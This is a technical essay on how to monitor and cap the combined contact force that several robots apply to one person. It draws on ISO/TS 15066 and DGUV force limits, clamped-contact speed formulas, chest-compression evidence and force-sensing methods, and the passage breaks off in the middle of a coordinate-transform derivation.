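# Monitoring and limiting the total contact force on one person from several robots

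## What a force-limited robot guarantees, and what it does not when there are several

Some robots work close enough to people to touch them, by accident or as part of the task. In power and force limiting, the people who build and install a robot make that contact acceptable by keeping force, pressure or energy below limits that vary by body part. Each robot has its own limit, so when several robots touch one person at once, the separate limits do not bound the combined load on that person. Limiting the total contact force means measuring the combined force of all the robots on that person and keeping it below a cap, the total-force limit.

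Suppose a person lies on their back on the floor and four robots press on different spots on the chest, each with a steady 130 N. The limit for steady pressing on the chest is 140 N, so every robot complies. Together they press with 520 N, the weight of about 53 kg. The floor prevents the chest from moving away, and none of the four controllers would stop its robot, because each force is within the limit. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that all four robots work as their makers specified.

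The 140 N limit comes from the annex to *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. DGUV notes under the table that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted the values in its technical specification ISO/TS 15066. The limit depends on where the robot presses. For the abdomen it is only 110 N, so a single robot pressing there with 130 N would exceed it.

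### How one robot keeps to its limit

ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), describes four ways for a person and a robot to share a space. The robot can stand still while the person is near, follow the person's guiding hand, slow down as the gap closes, or keep moving with its force limited. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), only the last accounts for physical contact.

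Some means of limiting force are active, such as force and torque sensors, touch-sensitive covers and caps on speed, and others are passive, such as padding and rounded edges. DGUV requires the robot's safety functions to be safety-rated, which means that engineers have designed and assessed them so that dangerous failures occur less often than a stated rate. An ordinary software setting that happens to keep the force low does not count, so installers measuring the robot's force have to switch it off or assume the worst case. That rule would be a serious problem for any scheme that limits the force of several robots by sending them messages over an ordinary network.

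In a worked example from the insurers' research institute, BGIA (2009), a robot fits parts into a console while a worker holds the cables out of its way. During set-up, the installer records the force that the robot needs at each point of its path, which varies by 8 N either way over 100 runs. In production, the controller compares the actual force with the recorded curve, treats any difference above 8 N as a collision, and reverses the robot. The robot has to reverse before the force on the worker's arm or hand reaches 180 N, which corresponds to 2.4 mm of compression at the tissue stiffness that BGIA assumes, 75 N/mm.

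That loop uses only the robot's own force signal. If a second robot pressed on the same worker's shoulder, the first robot's controller would still compare only its own force with its own curve.

### Bumps, presses and a second robot behind the person

The limits depend on the kind of contact, which ISO classifies by whether the person can get away. Transient contact is short, such as a bump, and the body part can recoil from it. Quasi-static contact is slow or sustained, such as pressing or trapping. According to Zanella and colleagues, the specification divides the two at half a second and sets transient limits at least twice as high as quasi-static ones. DGUV's table uses a factor of exactly two, which gives 280 N for a bump on the chest, but it gives no transient allowance for the skull, forehead or face.

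A third term, clamped contact, means contact with a body part that cannot move away because a wall, a floor or another robot holds it. ISO's definition of quasi-static contact already allows for clamping by another robot, since the body part may be caught against "another fixed or moving part of the robot cell".

So the limit that applies to one robot can depend on where another robot stands. A 200 N bump to the chest is within the limit if the worker can step back. If a second robot blocks the way and the force persists, the contact is quasi-static, for which the limit is 140 N. The first robot behaves the same way in both situations and cannot distinguish them unless it is given information about the second.

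The effect on speed is larger still. Zanella and colleagues reconstruct how a force limit becomes a speed limit. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses joined by a spring, which stands for the soft tissue. The tissue takes its greatest load at the moment of greatest compression, when the two masses move at the same speed. Setting the energy in the spring at that moment equal to the most the tissue can tolerate gives the highest permissible speed of approach:

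v = (F / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

F is the force limit, k the stiffness of the tissue, m_R the effective mass of the robot and m_H the effective mass of the body part. If something holds the body part in place, m_H is effectively infinite and the last term becomes zero.

For a forearm with an effective mass of 2 kg, a stiffness of 40 N/mm and a transient limit of 320 N, and a robot with an assumed effective mass of 10 kg, the formula permits 1.24 m/s if the arm is free to recoil and 0.51 m/s if it is not. At 1 m/s, the peak force would be about 260 N on the free arm and about 630 N on the clamped arm, nearly twice the limit. These figures come from a model that treats tissue as a perfect spring, which real tissue is not. Even so, the force would very likely be higher on the clamped arm, so an installer who approved 1 m/s with empty space behind the worker's arm would have to reassess that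 speed if another robot stopped there. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 does not treat the clamped case explicitly in its speed constraint, and they recommend the stricter formula wherever the body part cannot move.

### Where the numbers come from

According to the notes to DGUV's table, the force limits, including 140 N, come from a review of 180 literature sources and are not measured human tolerances. They mark the threshold of injuries too slight to reach grade 1, "minor", on the Abbreviated Injury Scale that trauma doctors use. Only the pressure limits come from the pain tests that DGUV commissioned at the University of Mainz, which covered 29 points on the body in 100 healthy adults. Zanella and colleagues instead trace both the force and the pressure limits to those tests.

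The dates support DGUV, as does a comparison of the two tables for the trunk. BGIA had already published a value of 140 N for the chest in 2009, based on a literature survey, and the final report from Mainz is from December 2014.

| Body region | Sustained force, BGIA and DGUV | Impact force, BGIA | Impact force, DGUV | Sustained pressure, BGIA | Sustained pressure, DGUV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
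| Chest | 140 N | 210 N | 280 N | 45 N/cm² | 120–170 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 160 N | 220 N | 35 N/cm² | 140 N/cm² |
| Pelvis | 180 N | 250 N | 360 N | 75 N/cm² | 210 N/cm² |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 250 N | 420 N | 70 N/cm² | 160–210 N/cm² |

The pressure limits rose by a factor of two to four after the pain tests, while the limits on sustained force did not change. The limits on impact force rose because DGUV replaced BGIA's separate values with the factor of two, which it also took from the literature and regards as cautious.

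DGUV set the pressure limits at the third quartile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, the value that three quarters of the thresholds did not exceed. At the limit, most of the volunteers would already have begun to feel pain. Such a limit may be sensible for rare accidents at work, but it is less obviously right for a robot that touches someone all day.

The weakness is different in the four-robot case. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, an account of how the limits came about, reports that the Mainz team applied its loads with a small angular plunger. Such a test shows when one spot begins to hurt, but not what happens to breathing or the ribs when four broad pads press at once. With broad pads the pressure limit hardly matters, because 130 N spread evenly over 20 cm² is 6.5 N/cm², far below any value in the table. Protection then depends on the force limit, which has no dedicated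 experiment behind it.

These numbers will probably change. ISO warned in the 2016 specification that it expected the values to evolve. DGUV has since run impact studies with the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation to check the literature values against measurements, and has passed the results to the standards committees. Anyone who builds a total-force limit on this table should make the values easy to replace.

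### One contact, one region, one person

The 140 N limit applies to the force on one area of contact, not to the sum of forces from several robots. BGIA defines its force values as the "maximum permissible external acting total force on the collision area", where "total" covers the whole of that area, over which the pressure may be uneven. Four robots touching a person at four separate spots make four collision areas, each with its own total.

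Since the table's rows are body regions, a cautious engineer could take 140 N as the most that the chest may bear from all sources together. The four robots would then exceed the limit. BGIA's definition does not require this stricter reading, however, and even this reading would limit only the force on each region, not the total force on the person. One robot could press on the chest with 140 N, a second on the abdomen with 110 N and a third on the pelvis with 180 N. Each region would be at its limit, and the front of the trunk would carry 430 N, the weight of about 44 kg.

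In the usual test, the installer fixes a measuring device where contact might occur and lets the robot run into it. The device has a force sensor behind a spring about as stiff as the body part (25 N/mm for the chest). DGUV describes no test in which two robots press at the same time. Yet it limits force partly to protect deeper tissue and partly to keep contact from knocking the operator over. The risk of being knocked over depends on the total force on the person, and pushes from several robots on the same side would add up.

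The four-robot case, in which a person lies on the floor under four robot arms, should not arise in a factory cell that follows DGUV's advice. DGUV tells designers to prevent clamping, to confine it to the person's arms and hands where they cannot prevent it entirely, and always to provide a way for a trapped person to get free. But this protection comes from the layout and from an installer who has seen every machine in the cell, not from the force limits. Where robots with different owners move among people, there may be no one who has seen every machine.

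### What the industrial standard covers

The current rules are in ISO 10218-2:2025, the safety standard for installing industrial robots and the cells they work in. According to Zanella and colleagues, its Annex M keeps the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066 unchanged. The annex is informative, which means it gives guidance but does not itself set requirements.

The public introduction to BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), the British edition of the ISO standard, drops the term "collaborative robot". ISO reasons that only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece and task, can be collaborative. The standard also has a clause on assessing the risk of contact between operators and the application's moving parts. An installer who puts four robots into one application therefore has good grounds to consider their combined effect on a person, even without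 a rule for adding up the forces. It is harder to see four robots as one application when four companies bring them into the same room.

Several headings in the contents list concern more than one machine, including span of control (which machines a given control acts on), operating modes for multi-robot applications, simultaneous motion and adjacent robot cells. The clauses are short, and those on span of control, the reach of the emergency stop and multi-robot modes all begin on the same page. Judging by their titles, they cover who commands which machine and what stops together, not the load on a person's body. A rule for summing forces would fit better in the three pages or so on power and force limiting, or in Annex M.

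It is unclear from the public text whether the standard has a rule for adding up contact forces from several robots. ISO sells the full standard, which is 223 pages in English, and the free preview ends within the opening pages. The public part contains no such rule, and web searches on the standard's wording turn up none. A designer who wants to rely on there being no rule should first buy the standard and check the clause on power and force limiting.

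ISO's scope, by contrast, is public and clearly excludes consumer products in household use, service robots to which the public has access, medical and healthcare uses, and the lifting or transporting of people. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the companion standard for the robot itself, also excludes household consumer products. The standards are meant for working adults in places closed to the public, and BGIA also recommended that the workers be healthy and qualified for the task. ISO noted in 2016 that the principles could be useful in other areas of robotics. Still, applying the 140 N figure to a frail person at home goes beyond its intended use, and applying it to the total force from several robots extends it further.

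### Four ways to limit the combined load

There are four main proposals for closing the gap, and a working system might well combine them.

- A shared safety controller is one device that receives contact data from several robots and can restrict or stop all of them.
- A force budget is a total-force limit treated as a quantity to divide, so that each robot has a share, the part it may use at a given moment.
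- Outside sensing measures the contact with cameras or with sensors that the person wears, and so does not depend on what the robots report.
- A cross-robot interlock is a link by which the state of one robot stops or restricts another.

Simple ways of limiting the total force have flaws. If a system took 140 N as the total limit for the chest, which no known standard does, and split it equally among four robots, each could press with only 35 N, about the weight of 3.6 kg, even while the other three were idle. An interlock that stops all four robots may not help the person underneath either, because a protective stop (an automatic stop made to protect a person) may leave the robots holding their positions on the chest, where they can go on pressing. A compromised robot, whose software no longer does what its owner and maker intend because of an attack, a bad update or its own control system,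 may also report a false force or exceed its share.

A limited literature search found no published system that sums the contact force on one person across separate robots, although it did find parts of such a system. This is weak evidence that none exists. A manufacturer could have built the function into a multi-arm cell without publishing it, or researchers could have described it in other terms, such as a problem of several arms holding one object.

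## Choosing what to limit and setting the number

The forces in the four-robot example are easy to add because all four robots push in the same direction. When robots push from different sides, the total depends on how the forces are added, and a load that is severe by one measure can be zero by another. A designer therefore has to choose which quantity to limit before setting the limit.

### Three measures of combined load

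Let f be one contact force on the person, including its direction. The contacts must include floors, walls and furniture as well as robots, because a floor pushing back against someone's spine compresses the chest just as the robot arm pressing from above does.

The resultant force, R = Σf, is the vector sum of all the contact forces. It tends to move the person, so it is the quantity to watch when several pushes might knock someone over. The summed force, S = Σ|f|, adds the sizes of the forces and ignores their directions. The squeeze force, C, is the part of the forces that cancels out along a chosen line through the body:

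C = ½(Σ|f·n| − |Σf·n|)

Here n is the direction of the line, and f·n is the part of a force that acts along it. If the pushes one way along the line total P and the pushes the other way total Q, the first sum in the formula is P + Q and the second is the difference between P and Q, so C is the smaller of the two totals. C is a simple measure derived for this problem. It does not come from a standard and has not been checked against injuries.

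| Situation | R | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 130 N push on a person who is free to move | 130 N | 130 N | 0 |
| Two 130 N pushes from opposite sides | 0 | 260 N | 130 N |
| Four 130 N pushes on a person on the floor, floor left out | 520 N | 520 N | 0 |
| The same four pushes, floor counted | 0 | 1,040 N | 520 N |

A limit on R alone would allow two robots to crush a person between them with any force, as long as they pushed equally hard. A limit on C would not account for the load on the chest in the floor case if the system left out the floor's force. The table ignores the person's weight. Including it for a 70 kg person adds 687 N to the floor's force, which raises R to 687 N and S to 1,727 N in the last row. C stays at 520 N because the downward pushes are still the smaller total.

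*Modelling physical contacts to evaluate the individual risk in a dense crowd* (Wang, Shen and Weng, 2023) draws much the same distinction. Its "contact force" is the vector sum of the forces on a person, which moves them, while its "crushing force" measures compression and can be large even when the contact force is zero. This may have happened in a crush at a rock concert in Cincinnati. Bodies lay in a line about 9 m from a wall, and *Pressure modelling/analysis*, a text on crowd forces, infers that people at the back pressed forward while those in front pushed back off the wall.

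*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety margin of 1 − F/F_max, where F is the size of the resultant contact force and F_max is the limit for the situation. It notes that clamping needs additional criteria. These are essential with several robots, because opposed forces cancel in the resultant. If a designer applied the formula to all the contacts on one person, two opposed pushes of 1,000 N each would give a margin of 1, the same as no contact.

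S has the practical advantage that it can be calculated without knowing the directions of the forces. When robots press a person who is at rest against a flat floor or wall, the squeeze they cause cannot exceed the sum of the robots' own forces. It reaches that sum when all the robots push in the same direction and the surface supports the whole load. Capping the robots' summed force at 140 N therefore also caps C at 140 N, without measuring the force from the floor or wall. A narrow gap is an exception, because it can act as a wedge and multiply the push. The cap also forbids some harmless contact. For example, two robots pressing from opposite sides with 100 N each would exceed it, although C is only 100 N.

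### What the sums leave out

None of the three measures accounts for where on the body the forces act. Two robots that pull a person's wrists apart with 130 N each produce the same C as two that squeeze the chest between them with 130 N each. If one robot presses the person's chest against the floor with 130 N and another does the same to the thigh, C is 260 N for the whole body, although the chest carries only half of that. It makes sense to calculate C separately for the trunk and to record whether the forces point inward or outward.

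Twisting also depends on where the forces act. If two opposed 130 N pushes on an arm are 30 cm apart, they produce a turning load of 39 N·m, part of which the elbow or shoulder has to resist. R, S and C are the same as when the pushes line up exactly, so a system that protects joints would need data on the limb's posture and the point of each contact.

The sums also do not reflect the size of the contact area. A force of 130 N through an edge of half a square centimetre produces a pressure of 260 N/cm², well above every value for the chest in DGUV's table. A system with a total-force limit therefore still needs the limits for each contact.

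Duration matters most for breathing. *A numerical study of contact force in competitive evacuation* cites deaths 15 seconds after a load of 6,227 N and four to six minutes after a load of 1,112 N. Wang and colleagues combine load and time in a single risk score, which runs from 0 for comfort to 5 for danger and uses a formula from earlier experiments:

risk = A[ln(f + U)]^η × [ln(D + V)]^μ − Bf − W

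In this formula, f is the average load on the person, D is how long it lasts, and the other letters are constants. With D in seconds, 520 N for five minutes scores 2.9. But five minutes with no load scores 2.2, so the formula cannot be used to set a limit for long, light contact.

A limit on force needs a second rule that keeps a way out open, because robots can trap a person without applying any force. If four padded arms close around someone and stop a centimetre short of the skin, all three measures are zero, yet the person cannot leave. Struggling may add to the danger. *Incidents of sudden death during restraint of agitated individuals in Sweden*, which covers cases from 1992 to 2024, compares people whose hearts stopped during restraint with other cardiac-arrest patients and attributes the difference in their blood acidity to the intense struggle beforehand.

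### How a second robot removes the room to recoil

A second robot can make the first one unsafe without touching anyone. The safety case for a robot, meaning the documented argument that it is safe for its task, depends partly on what surrounds the person. The speed formula that Zanella and colleagues reconstruct shows by how much. A free body part recoils, so some of the robot's energy remains as motion, whereas the tissue of a clamped one has to absorb all of it. Dividing the permitted speed for a free body part by the speed for a clamped one gives:

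v_free / v_clamped = √(1 + m_R/m_H)

The force limit and the tissue stiffness cancel, so in this model the ratio depends only on the two effective masses, m_R for the robot and m_H for the body part. In the earlier example of a 10 kg robot and a 2 kg forearm, the ratio is √6, so the robot may approach a free arm about 2.4 times as fast as a clamped one.

The effect is largest for light body parts. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) quotes effective masses from the 2024 draft of ISO 10218-2: 0.6 kg for the hand, 2.6 kg for the forearm and 5.6 kg for the whole arm. With the same 10 kg robot, these give ratios of 4.2, 2.2 and 1.7. The difference can be even greater for sharp tools. The paper cites experiments in which serious skin injuries occurred at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the struck part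 was free than when it was clamped.

A robot that has stopped just behind someone's arm could trap the arm if another robot strikes it, even though the stopped robot has applied no force and its operator may consider standing still its safest state. A system that only adds up contact forces would detect nothing before the strike, so it also has to track the robots' positions.

### Predicting clamped contact

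Thumm and colleagues' SARA shield software works out in advance whether a contact could clamp the person, but only for one robot. In every control cycle, it plans a short step followed by a braking manoeuvre to a full stop. It calculates everywhere the robot's links (the rigid sections between its joints) could be during that time, and everywhere the person's body parts could reach at up to 1.6 m/s. If these regions overlap, contact is possible, and the robot takes the step only if its kinetic energy is below the limit for that type of contact. If its energy is too high, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

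A body part that can reach two links at once might be clamped between them. The software rules this out if the gap is wider than the body part, if the links are not moving toward each other, or if the robot's construction prevents it. It takes the body part's width from the 95th percentile of human measurements. It uses similar tests for clamping against a wall or table.

Several body parts at once are harder to handle than one, because a gap wide enough for one hand may be too narrow for two. SARA shield groups all the body parts that could touch one another, even if they belong to different people. It treats each group as a single part whose diameter is the sum of its members' diameters, and applies the lowest energy limit in the group.

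The energy limits vary greatly with the shape of the tool. For a clamped chest, the software allows 1.6 J from a blunt surface but only 0.02 J from an edge. If the chest is free to move, the limit for the edge rises to 0.2 J.

Thumm and colleagues tested the software on a single arm. They recorded six people doing five tasks beside the stopped robot, then simulated the robot's progress under different safety methods. With a sharp tool, the simulated robot completed 92.5% of the motion of an unrestricted robot when using SARA shield, and 59.2% when using a method that stops the robot before any contact. When SARA shield did not distinguish between free and clamped contact, the figure was 82.3%. In collisions with a measuring device representing five clamped body parts, no reading exceeded its force limit. These tests support the method for the first impact from one robot. A separate force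 sensor on the tool limited sustained pressing, with a reaction time of up to 100 ms.

SARA shield does not add up loads, even within one robot. It checks each pair of link and body part separately, so two links could each deliver the permitted energy at the same time. The geometric test would extend easily to several robots, since the software could put all their links on one list. The assumptions behind it would be harder to keep:

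- Thumm and colleagues assume a fixed map of everything that a person could be clamped against. Another robot moves, so it would have to send its planned positions and braking path in every cycle, using a shared clock and coordinate system. Their controller ran at 166.7 Hz, which leaves about 6 ms per cycle.
- The method treats a fully stopped robot as safe indefinitely. If one robot stops while another keeps coming, the person can still be caught between them. The fallback would have to cover all the nearby robots together.
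- The closing speed between robot and person must not exceed the robot's own speed. A second robot could break this assumption by pushing the person towards the first.
- If two robots might strike the same body part in the same interval, the energy check would have to include both of them.

If the robots are not linked, each could treat the other's whole reach as occupied and apply the clamped limits wherever this leaves the person too little room. This would be safer but slower, and would still not limit the sum of their forces.

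### What the chest can bear

The pain limits for single contacts cannot be used to set a limit for the whole body, because they come from tests that pressed one small plunger against one spot at a time. A limit on squeezing the trunk must be based on evidence about breathing and broken ribs. *Exploring the Consequences of Crowd Compression Through Physics-Based Simulation* cites Fruin's conclusion that virtually all crowd deaths result from compressive asphyxia, in which pressure on the chest stops a person breathing, rather than trampling.

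The experiment most useful for robots tested a moderate load over several minutes. In *Thoracic weighting of restrained subjects during exhaustion recovery* (2021), Campbell, Dakin and colleagues placed sandbags weighing 35% of body weight on the upper backs of healthy men who lay face down. The average weight of the 17 men analysed implies a load of about 276 N. Each man bore the load for five minutes at rest and five more after hard cycling, while electrodes around his chest tracked the air in his lungs.

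The men generally found this uncomfortable but tolerable, and all stayed fully conscious. At rest, they breathed about 13% less air per minute with the weight on. After exercise, the volume left in the lungs at the end of a breath fell in all three groups. It then held steady in the men with their arms at their sides, but kept falling in those with their hands behind their back or head, by roughly 13% to 14% of a normal breath each minute. Campbell and colleagues take this as a sign that breathing was becoming harder work, although they did not measure muscle effort. They also note that a load on the lower back, where the ribs give more easily, might have had a stronger effect.

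The four robots would press with 520 N, almost twice that average load. *Acute forces required for fatal compression asphyxia* (Kroll, Still and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier experiment in which volunteers lying face down briefly bore more than this, up to 1,000 N on the back, without broken ribs or clinically significant effects on breathing. But Campbell and colleagues cite the same experiment as showing that weight on the back reduced the maximum amount of air the volunteers could move.

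Kroll and colleagues calculated the force that would cause flail chest, in which so many ribs break that the person cannot breathe properly. Their model of an adult man's ribcage gives 2,550 ± 250 N for a steady load across the chest and about 4,050 N for a rapid one. They compared these figures with records of judicial pressing, in which English courts piled weights on defendants who refused to plead. The comparison is weak because they calculate a total of 243 kg for one of the deaths but later list the fatal weights as 284 and 320 kg. Three of the five authors disclosed that they had been experts in law-enforcement litigation.

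The fatal loads are uncertain. In one of those records, Nathaniel Hawes lay under 250 lb (1,112 N) for about seven minutes and survived, with severe chest pain afterwards. The crowd literature associates the same load with death in four to six minutes. The historical weights are doubtful and the crowd figure is second-hand, so neither is a sound basis for a limit.

A limit that only prevents broken ribs would be too high. *Accidental compression of the thoracic wall* (Voucharas, Vouchara and colleagues, 2024) describes three men aged 22 to 50 who died with little or no injury to their bones and vital organs after a truck trailer, an overturned vehicle and a stone slab crushed their chests. Kroll and colleagues exclude loads lasting more than four minutes from their model because deaths from prolonged crushing generally involve restricted breathing without flail chest.

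Crowd disasters suggest that such loads can be far below 2,550 N. *Unraveling the causes of the Seoul Halloween crowd-crush disaster* (Liang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) simulated the 2022 disaster with a model that treats a dense crowd as a fluid. Average pressure peaked at 1,063 N per metre of width, and the highest value was 1,961 N per metre. For a person 0.4 m wide, the size that Wang and colleagues use, these are roughly 425 N and 784 N. The conversion is crude and the pressures are simulated, but the four robots' 520 N falls within that range.

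None of these studies establishes a safe total for several robots. For a healthy adult, a reasonable starting limit for C on the trunk, from front to back, is 140 N, the existing limit for one contact on the chest. This is about half the average load in Campbell and colleagues' experiment and about a fifth of the weight of a 70 kg person. If any robot presses on the abdomen, the lower limit of 110 N is safer. Both values are cautious judgements rather than measured thresholds, and they need a time limit because the sandbag tests lasted only five minutes at a time.

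### Children and frail people

The evidence on older people is better for rib fractures than for breathing. Kent and Patrie (2004), in *Chest deflection tolerance to blunt anterior loading is sensitive to age*, analysed 93 tests in which researchers loaded the chests of human cadavers with a blunt hub, a seat belt, an air bag, or a belt and bag together. The risk of at least one broken rib reached 50% when the chest was compressed by 35% of its depth for a 30-year-old, but by only 13% for a 70-year-old. They found no significant effect from how the load was spread, so broad pads may protect an older person's skin without protecting the ribs.

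These results give limits for compression, and converting between compression and force is uncertain. At the 25 N/mm stiffness that DGUV's test uses for the chest, 520 N would compress it by about 21 mm, or 9% of an assumed depth of 220 mm. Kroll and colleagues' model of a healthy man's ribcage gives about half as much compression. The first estimate is uncomfortably close to 13%. The fitted risk curve can't show what would be safe, because it gives a 70-year-old a 15% risk of fracture even with no compression. Another reason for caution is that, according to Kroll and colleagues, chest compressions during resuscitation apply about 644 N and break ribs in 8% to 31% of cases, mostly in older patients.

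There is almost no evidence for setting a limit for children. The youngest cadaver in Kent and Patrie's data was 17, Campbell and colleagues tested men aged 19 to 44, and Kroll and colleagues say their model lacks validation for children, women and people with bone disease. Scaling the sandbag load by body weight, which is only a guess, gives 69 N for a 20 kg child. A single robot pressing with the adult limit of 140 N would apply about twice that. Voucharas and colleagues mention that tight swaddling can asphyxiate an infant, and Pagliarani and colleagues argue that contact near a premature baby's head or airway needs evidence specific to that vulnerability.

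A robot system for homes or hospitals should therefore not use the adult number as its default. Until there is better evidence, it could forbid several robots from pressing on the trunk of a child or frail person at the same time, and allow only the contacts a clinician has approved for that person. If it does not know who the person is, it should assume they are frail.

### Lifting needs a different rule

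Limits meant for pressing don't suit robots that are holding someone up, because less force does not make that person safer. A 70 kg person weighs about 687 N, so the robots must push up with that much force in total to hold the person clear of the floor. A cap of 140 N on R or S would make the lift impossible, and a controller that enforced the cap in mid-lift would drop the person.

The squeeze force C is a better measure for a simple lift. If the robots support the person from below, the upward forces total 687 N, no robot pushes down, and C along the vertical is zero. If two robots instead grip the sides of the trunk and rely on friction, with an assumed friction coefficient of 0.5, each has to press inward with 687 N to hold the person up. C from side to side is then 687 N, far above any limit the evidence could support.

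A lift can have a low C and still be unsafe. If one robot arm supports a person face down across the chest, C along the vertical is zero, because the formula includes contact forces but not gravity. Yet the person's weight would press the chest against the arm with several hundred newtons. This lift would exceed the limits for each contact, which also affect how many supports a lift needs. At DGUV's sustained limit of 210 N for the back and shoulders, robots would need at least four separate contacts to carry 687 N. Even this calculation uses the limit outside its intended purpose, because ISO's standard for industrial robot applications excludes lifting people.

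A rule for loads that support a person must therefore set a minimum as well as a maximum. The total upward force should stay close to the person's weight, with a small allowance for acceleration, such as 35 N for a 70 kg person at 0.5 m/s². The supports should avoid the front of the chest, the abdomen and the neck, and the squeeze limit should still apply along every axis.

The system also has to separate pressing from support when both happen at once. If one robot presses down with 130 N on a person whom other robots are holding up, those robots must supply 817 N. S is then 947 N, but C is 130 N, and the pressing limit should apply to C. To separate the two, the controller needs the direction of each force relative to gravity as well as its size.

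## Adding up the forces that the robots report

To calculate the resultant, summed or squeeze force, a shared safety controller needs the size, location and direction of the force each robot applies. It can get these from the robots, but many of them do not measure contact force directly. *Minimalist Compliance Control* (2026) lists widely used arms, hands and humanoids, including the Unitree G1, that lack force sensors at the hand or torque sensors in the joints. Their software has to infer the force from signals the robot already uses to move.

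### How a robot knows its own force

The cheapest signal is motor current. A motor's torque is roughly its current multiplied by a constant, so software can estimate the torque at each joint, subtract the torque that the same movement would need without contact, and attribute the remainder to contact. The remainder also includes any errors in the model of the movement, such as those caused by friction, slack in the gears and temperature. The method in *FACTR 2* (2026) trains a neural network on ten minutes of contact-free movement to predict these effects. It was tested on a Franka arm, a research robot with torque sensors in its joints. While a person pushed the arm, the network's estimate differed from the arm's own reading by an average of 0.55 N·m per joint, compared with 1.47 N·m for a conventional model. An error of 0.55 N·m corresponds to about 1 N of force if the contact is half a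 metre from the joint, but 5.5 N if it is 10 cm away.

Some gearboxes make contact forces almost undetectable from motor current. *NeuralActuator* (2026) fitted the current-to-torque constant for each joint of a small arm and got negative values for two joints, a sign that high-ratio gearboxes were masking the relation between current and torque. Current is also a poor measure of grip force. In *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (2026), gripper force estimated from current had a mean error of 4.20 N, and the estimate was often substantial when there was almost no force.

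Torque sensors inside the joints avoid much of this. A bench test of one joint in *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) gave an error of 0.032 N·m for a torque sensor and 0.164 N·m for motor current. The software still has to subtract the torque due to gravity and motion. What is left, τ, relates to the contact force F by

τ = JᵀF

where the matrix J describes how the contact point moves as each joint turns. Song, Liang and Zheng (2025), in *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration*, use the pattern of torques to locate the contact too. A push on one link loads the joints between that link and the base and has little effect on those further out, so the last joint with a significant torque marks the link. The software then searches along the link for the point and force that fit best. This covers the whole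 arm without extra hardware, but it assumes a single point of contact. Song and colleagues could check the force only indirectly: the torques that their estimates implied differed from the measured ones by 0.665 N·m on average.

In *Mixture of Flow Matching and Particle Filter for Proprioception-Based Online Contact Estimation*, Han and Kim (2026) tested contact force estimates on a Franka arm with a force sensor under its base, pressing on the arm with an instrumented tool in 200 trials. Their best estimate was off by 2.6 N with one contact and by 6.8 N per contact with two. Two nearby pushes in the same direction often look like one push midway between them, which has little effect on the total force. A harder problem is that quite different contacts can produce identical readings.

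Errors are larger without a force or torque sensor. In *Learning-Enhanced Observer for Sensorless Task-Null-Space Compliant Control*, Chen, Pan and Toker (2026) tested a standard estimator on an arm wiping a bowl. Its typical (root-mean-square) error was 7.5 N and its largest was 12.3 N, and both depended on the arm's posture. A learned correction reduced these to 0.73 N and 1.9 N, but it was trained only on forces of 0 to 4 N, so its accuracy at 130 N is unknown. A push on the arm's body can also distort the estimate of the force at its tip.

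Contact forces are harder still to estimate on legged robots, because they have no fixed base and the floor pushes on their feet. In *SixthSense*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an estimator for the Unitree G1 that uses only the robot's joint and motion sensors. With the robot standing, the estimator detected 86.7% of pushes and had a mean force error of 4.6 N. When it detected contact, it identified the correct link 66.9% of the time. Its force estimates arrive about half a second late, so they are better suited to slow pressing than to bumps. A missed contact adds nothing to the sum, however hard the robot is pressing. The training also covered only one contact at a time.

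A wrist sensor measures force directly, using an elastic structure that bends slightly under load (*Learning Physical Interaction*, 2026). The reference sensor in the SixthSense tests has a range of 200 N sideways and 400 N along its axis, with a rated nonlinearity of 1% of full scale, or 2 N and 4 N respectively. A wrist sensor registers only force that passes through it, so it does not detect the robot's elbow pressing on someone's chest. *TACT* (2025) gives wrist sensors as one reason why humanoid designers have tended to plan contact at the hands. Wrist sensors also miss grip force. If two fingers close on a person's arm with 100 N each, the forces cancel within the hand and the sensor reads zero.

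### Skin that measures pressure

Pressure-sensing skin can cover the parts of the robot that a wrist sensor misses. In *CushSense*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) built such a skin from soft fabric pads 3 cm square. Each pad is a capacitor whose reading changes as contact compresses it. They covered four sections of a robot arm with 56 pads, at about $7 a pad. In bench tests with forces up to 40 N, a pad's error was 0.58% of its 55 N range. For a safety limit, it matters more that the reading can differ by 3 N depending on whether the force is rising or falling, and that electrical noise amounts to 3.2% of the range, or about 1.8 N.

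Xu and colleagues also had the robot raise and lower the left legs of 15 blindfolded volunteers, with its arm under the ankle. Fourteen preferred CushSense to a version with thinner padding. That study measured comfort and perceived safety but did not measure the accuracy of the total force.

The bench results do not fully apply to four robots pressing on one chest. A 130 N press spread over 20 cm² would put 58.5 N on any pad it covered completely, just above the pad's range. If a press covered ten pads and each reading lagged by 3 N in the same direction, the total would be off by 30 N. A pad also becomes less sensitive when stretched around a joint and more sensitive when squashed sideways. *Pneumatic-Tomographic Tactile Skin for Multicontact Localization and Force Estimation* (2025) describes a similar weakness in skins that sense touch through electrical impedance, which are more sensitive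 in some places than in others.

CushSense estimates only the force at right angles to the pad. If a lift relied on friction against the sides of the trunk, the skin would measure the inward squeeze but not the upward force that holds the person.

Zeroing the sensors can also introduce errors. The arm skin in *TACTIC* (2026) sets each pad to zero before contact and accepts the zero only if recent readings have been stable. A robot that started up while resting steadily on someone might pass that test. It would then subtract the force of that contact from every later reading.

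### From separate reports to one total

In *Self-assembling Modular Aerial Robot for Versatile Aerial Tasks* (2026), flying modules that dock with one another share their estimates of the external force. Separate robots around a person are not physically connected, so the controller has to work out how to combine their readings.

It starts by putting the forces in one coordinate frame. Each robot reports force relative to its own base or hand, and the controller rotates it into the coordinates of the room:

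f_room = Rf_robot

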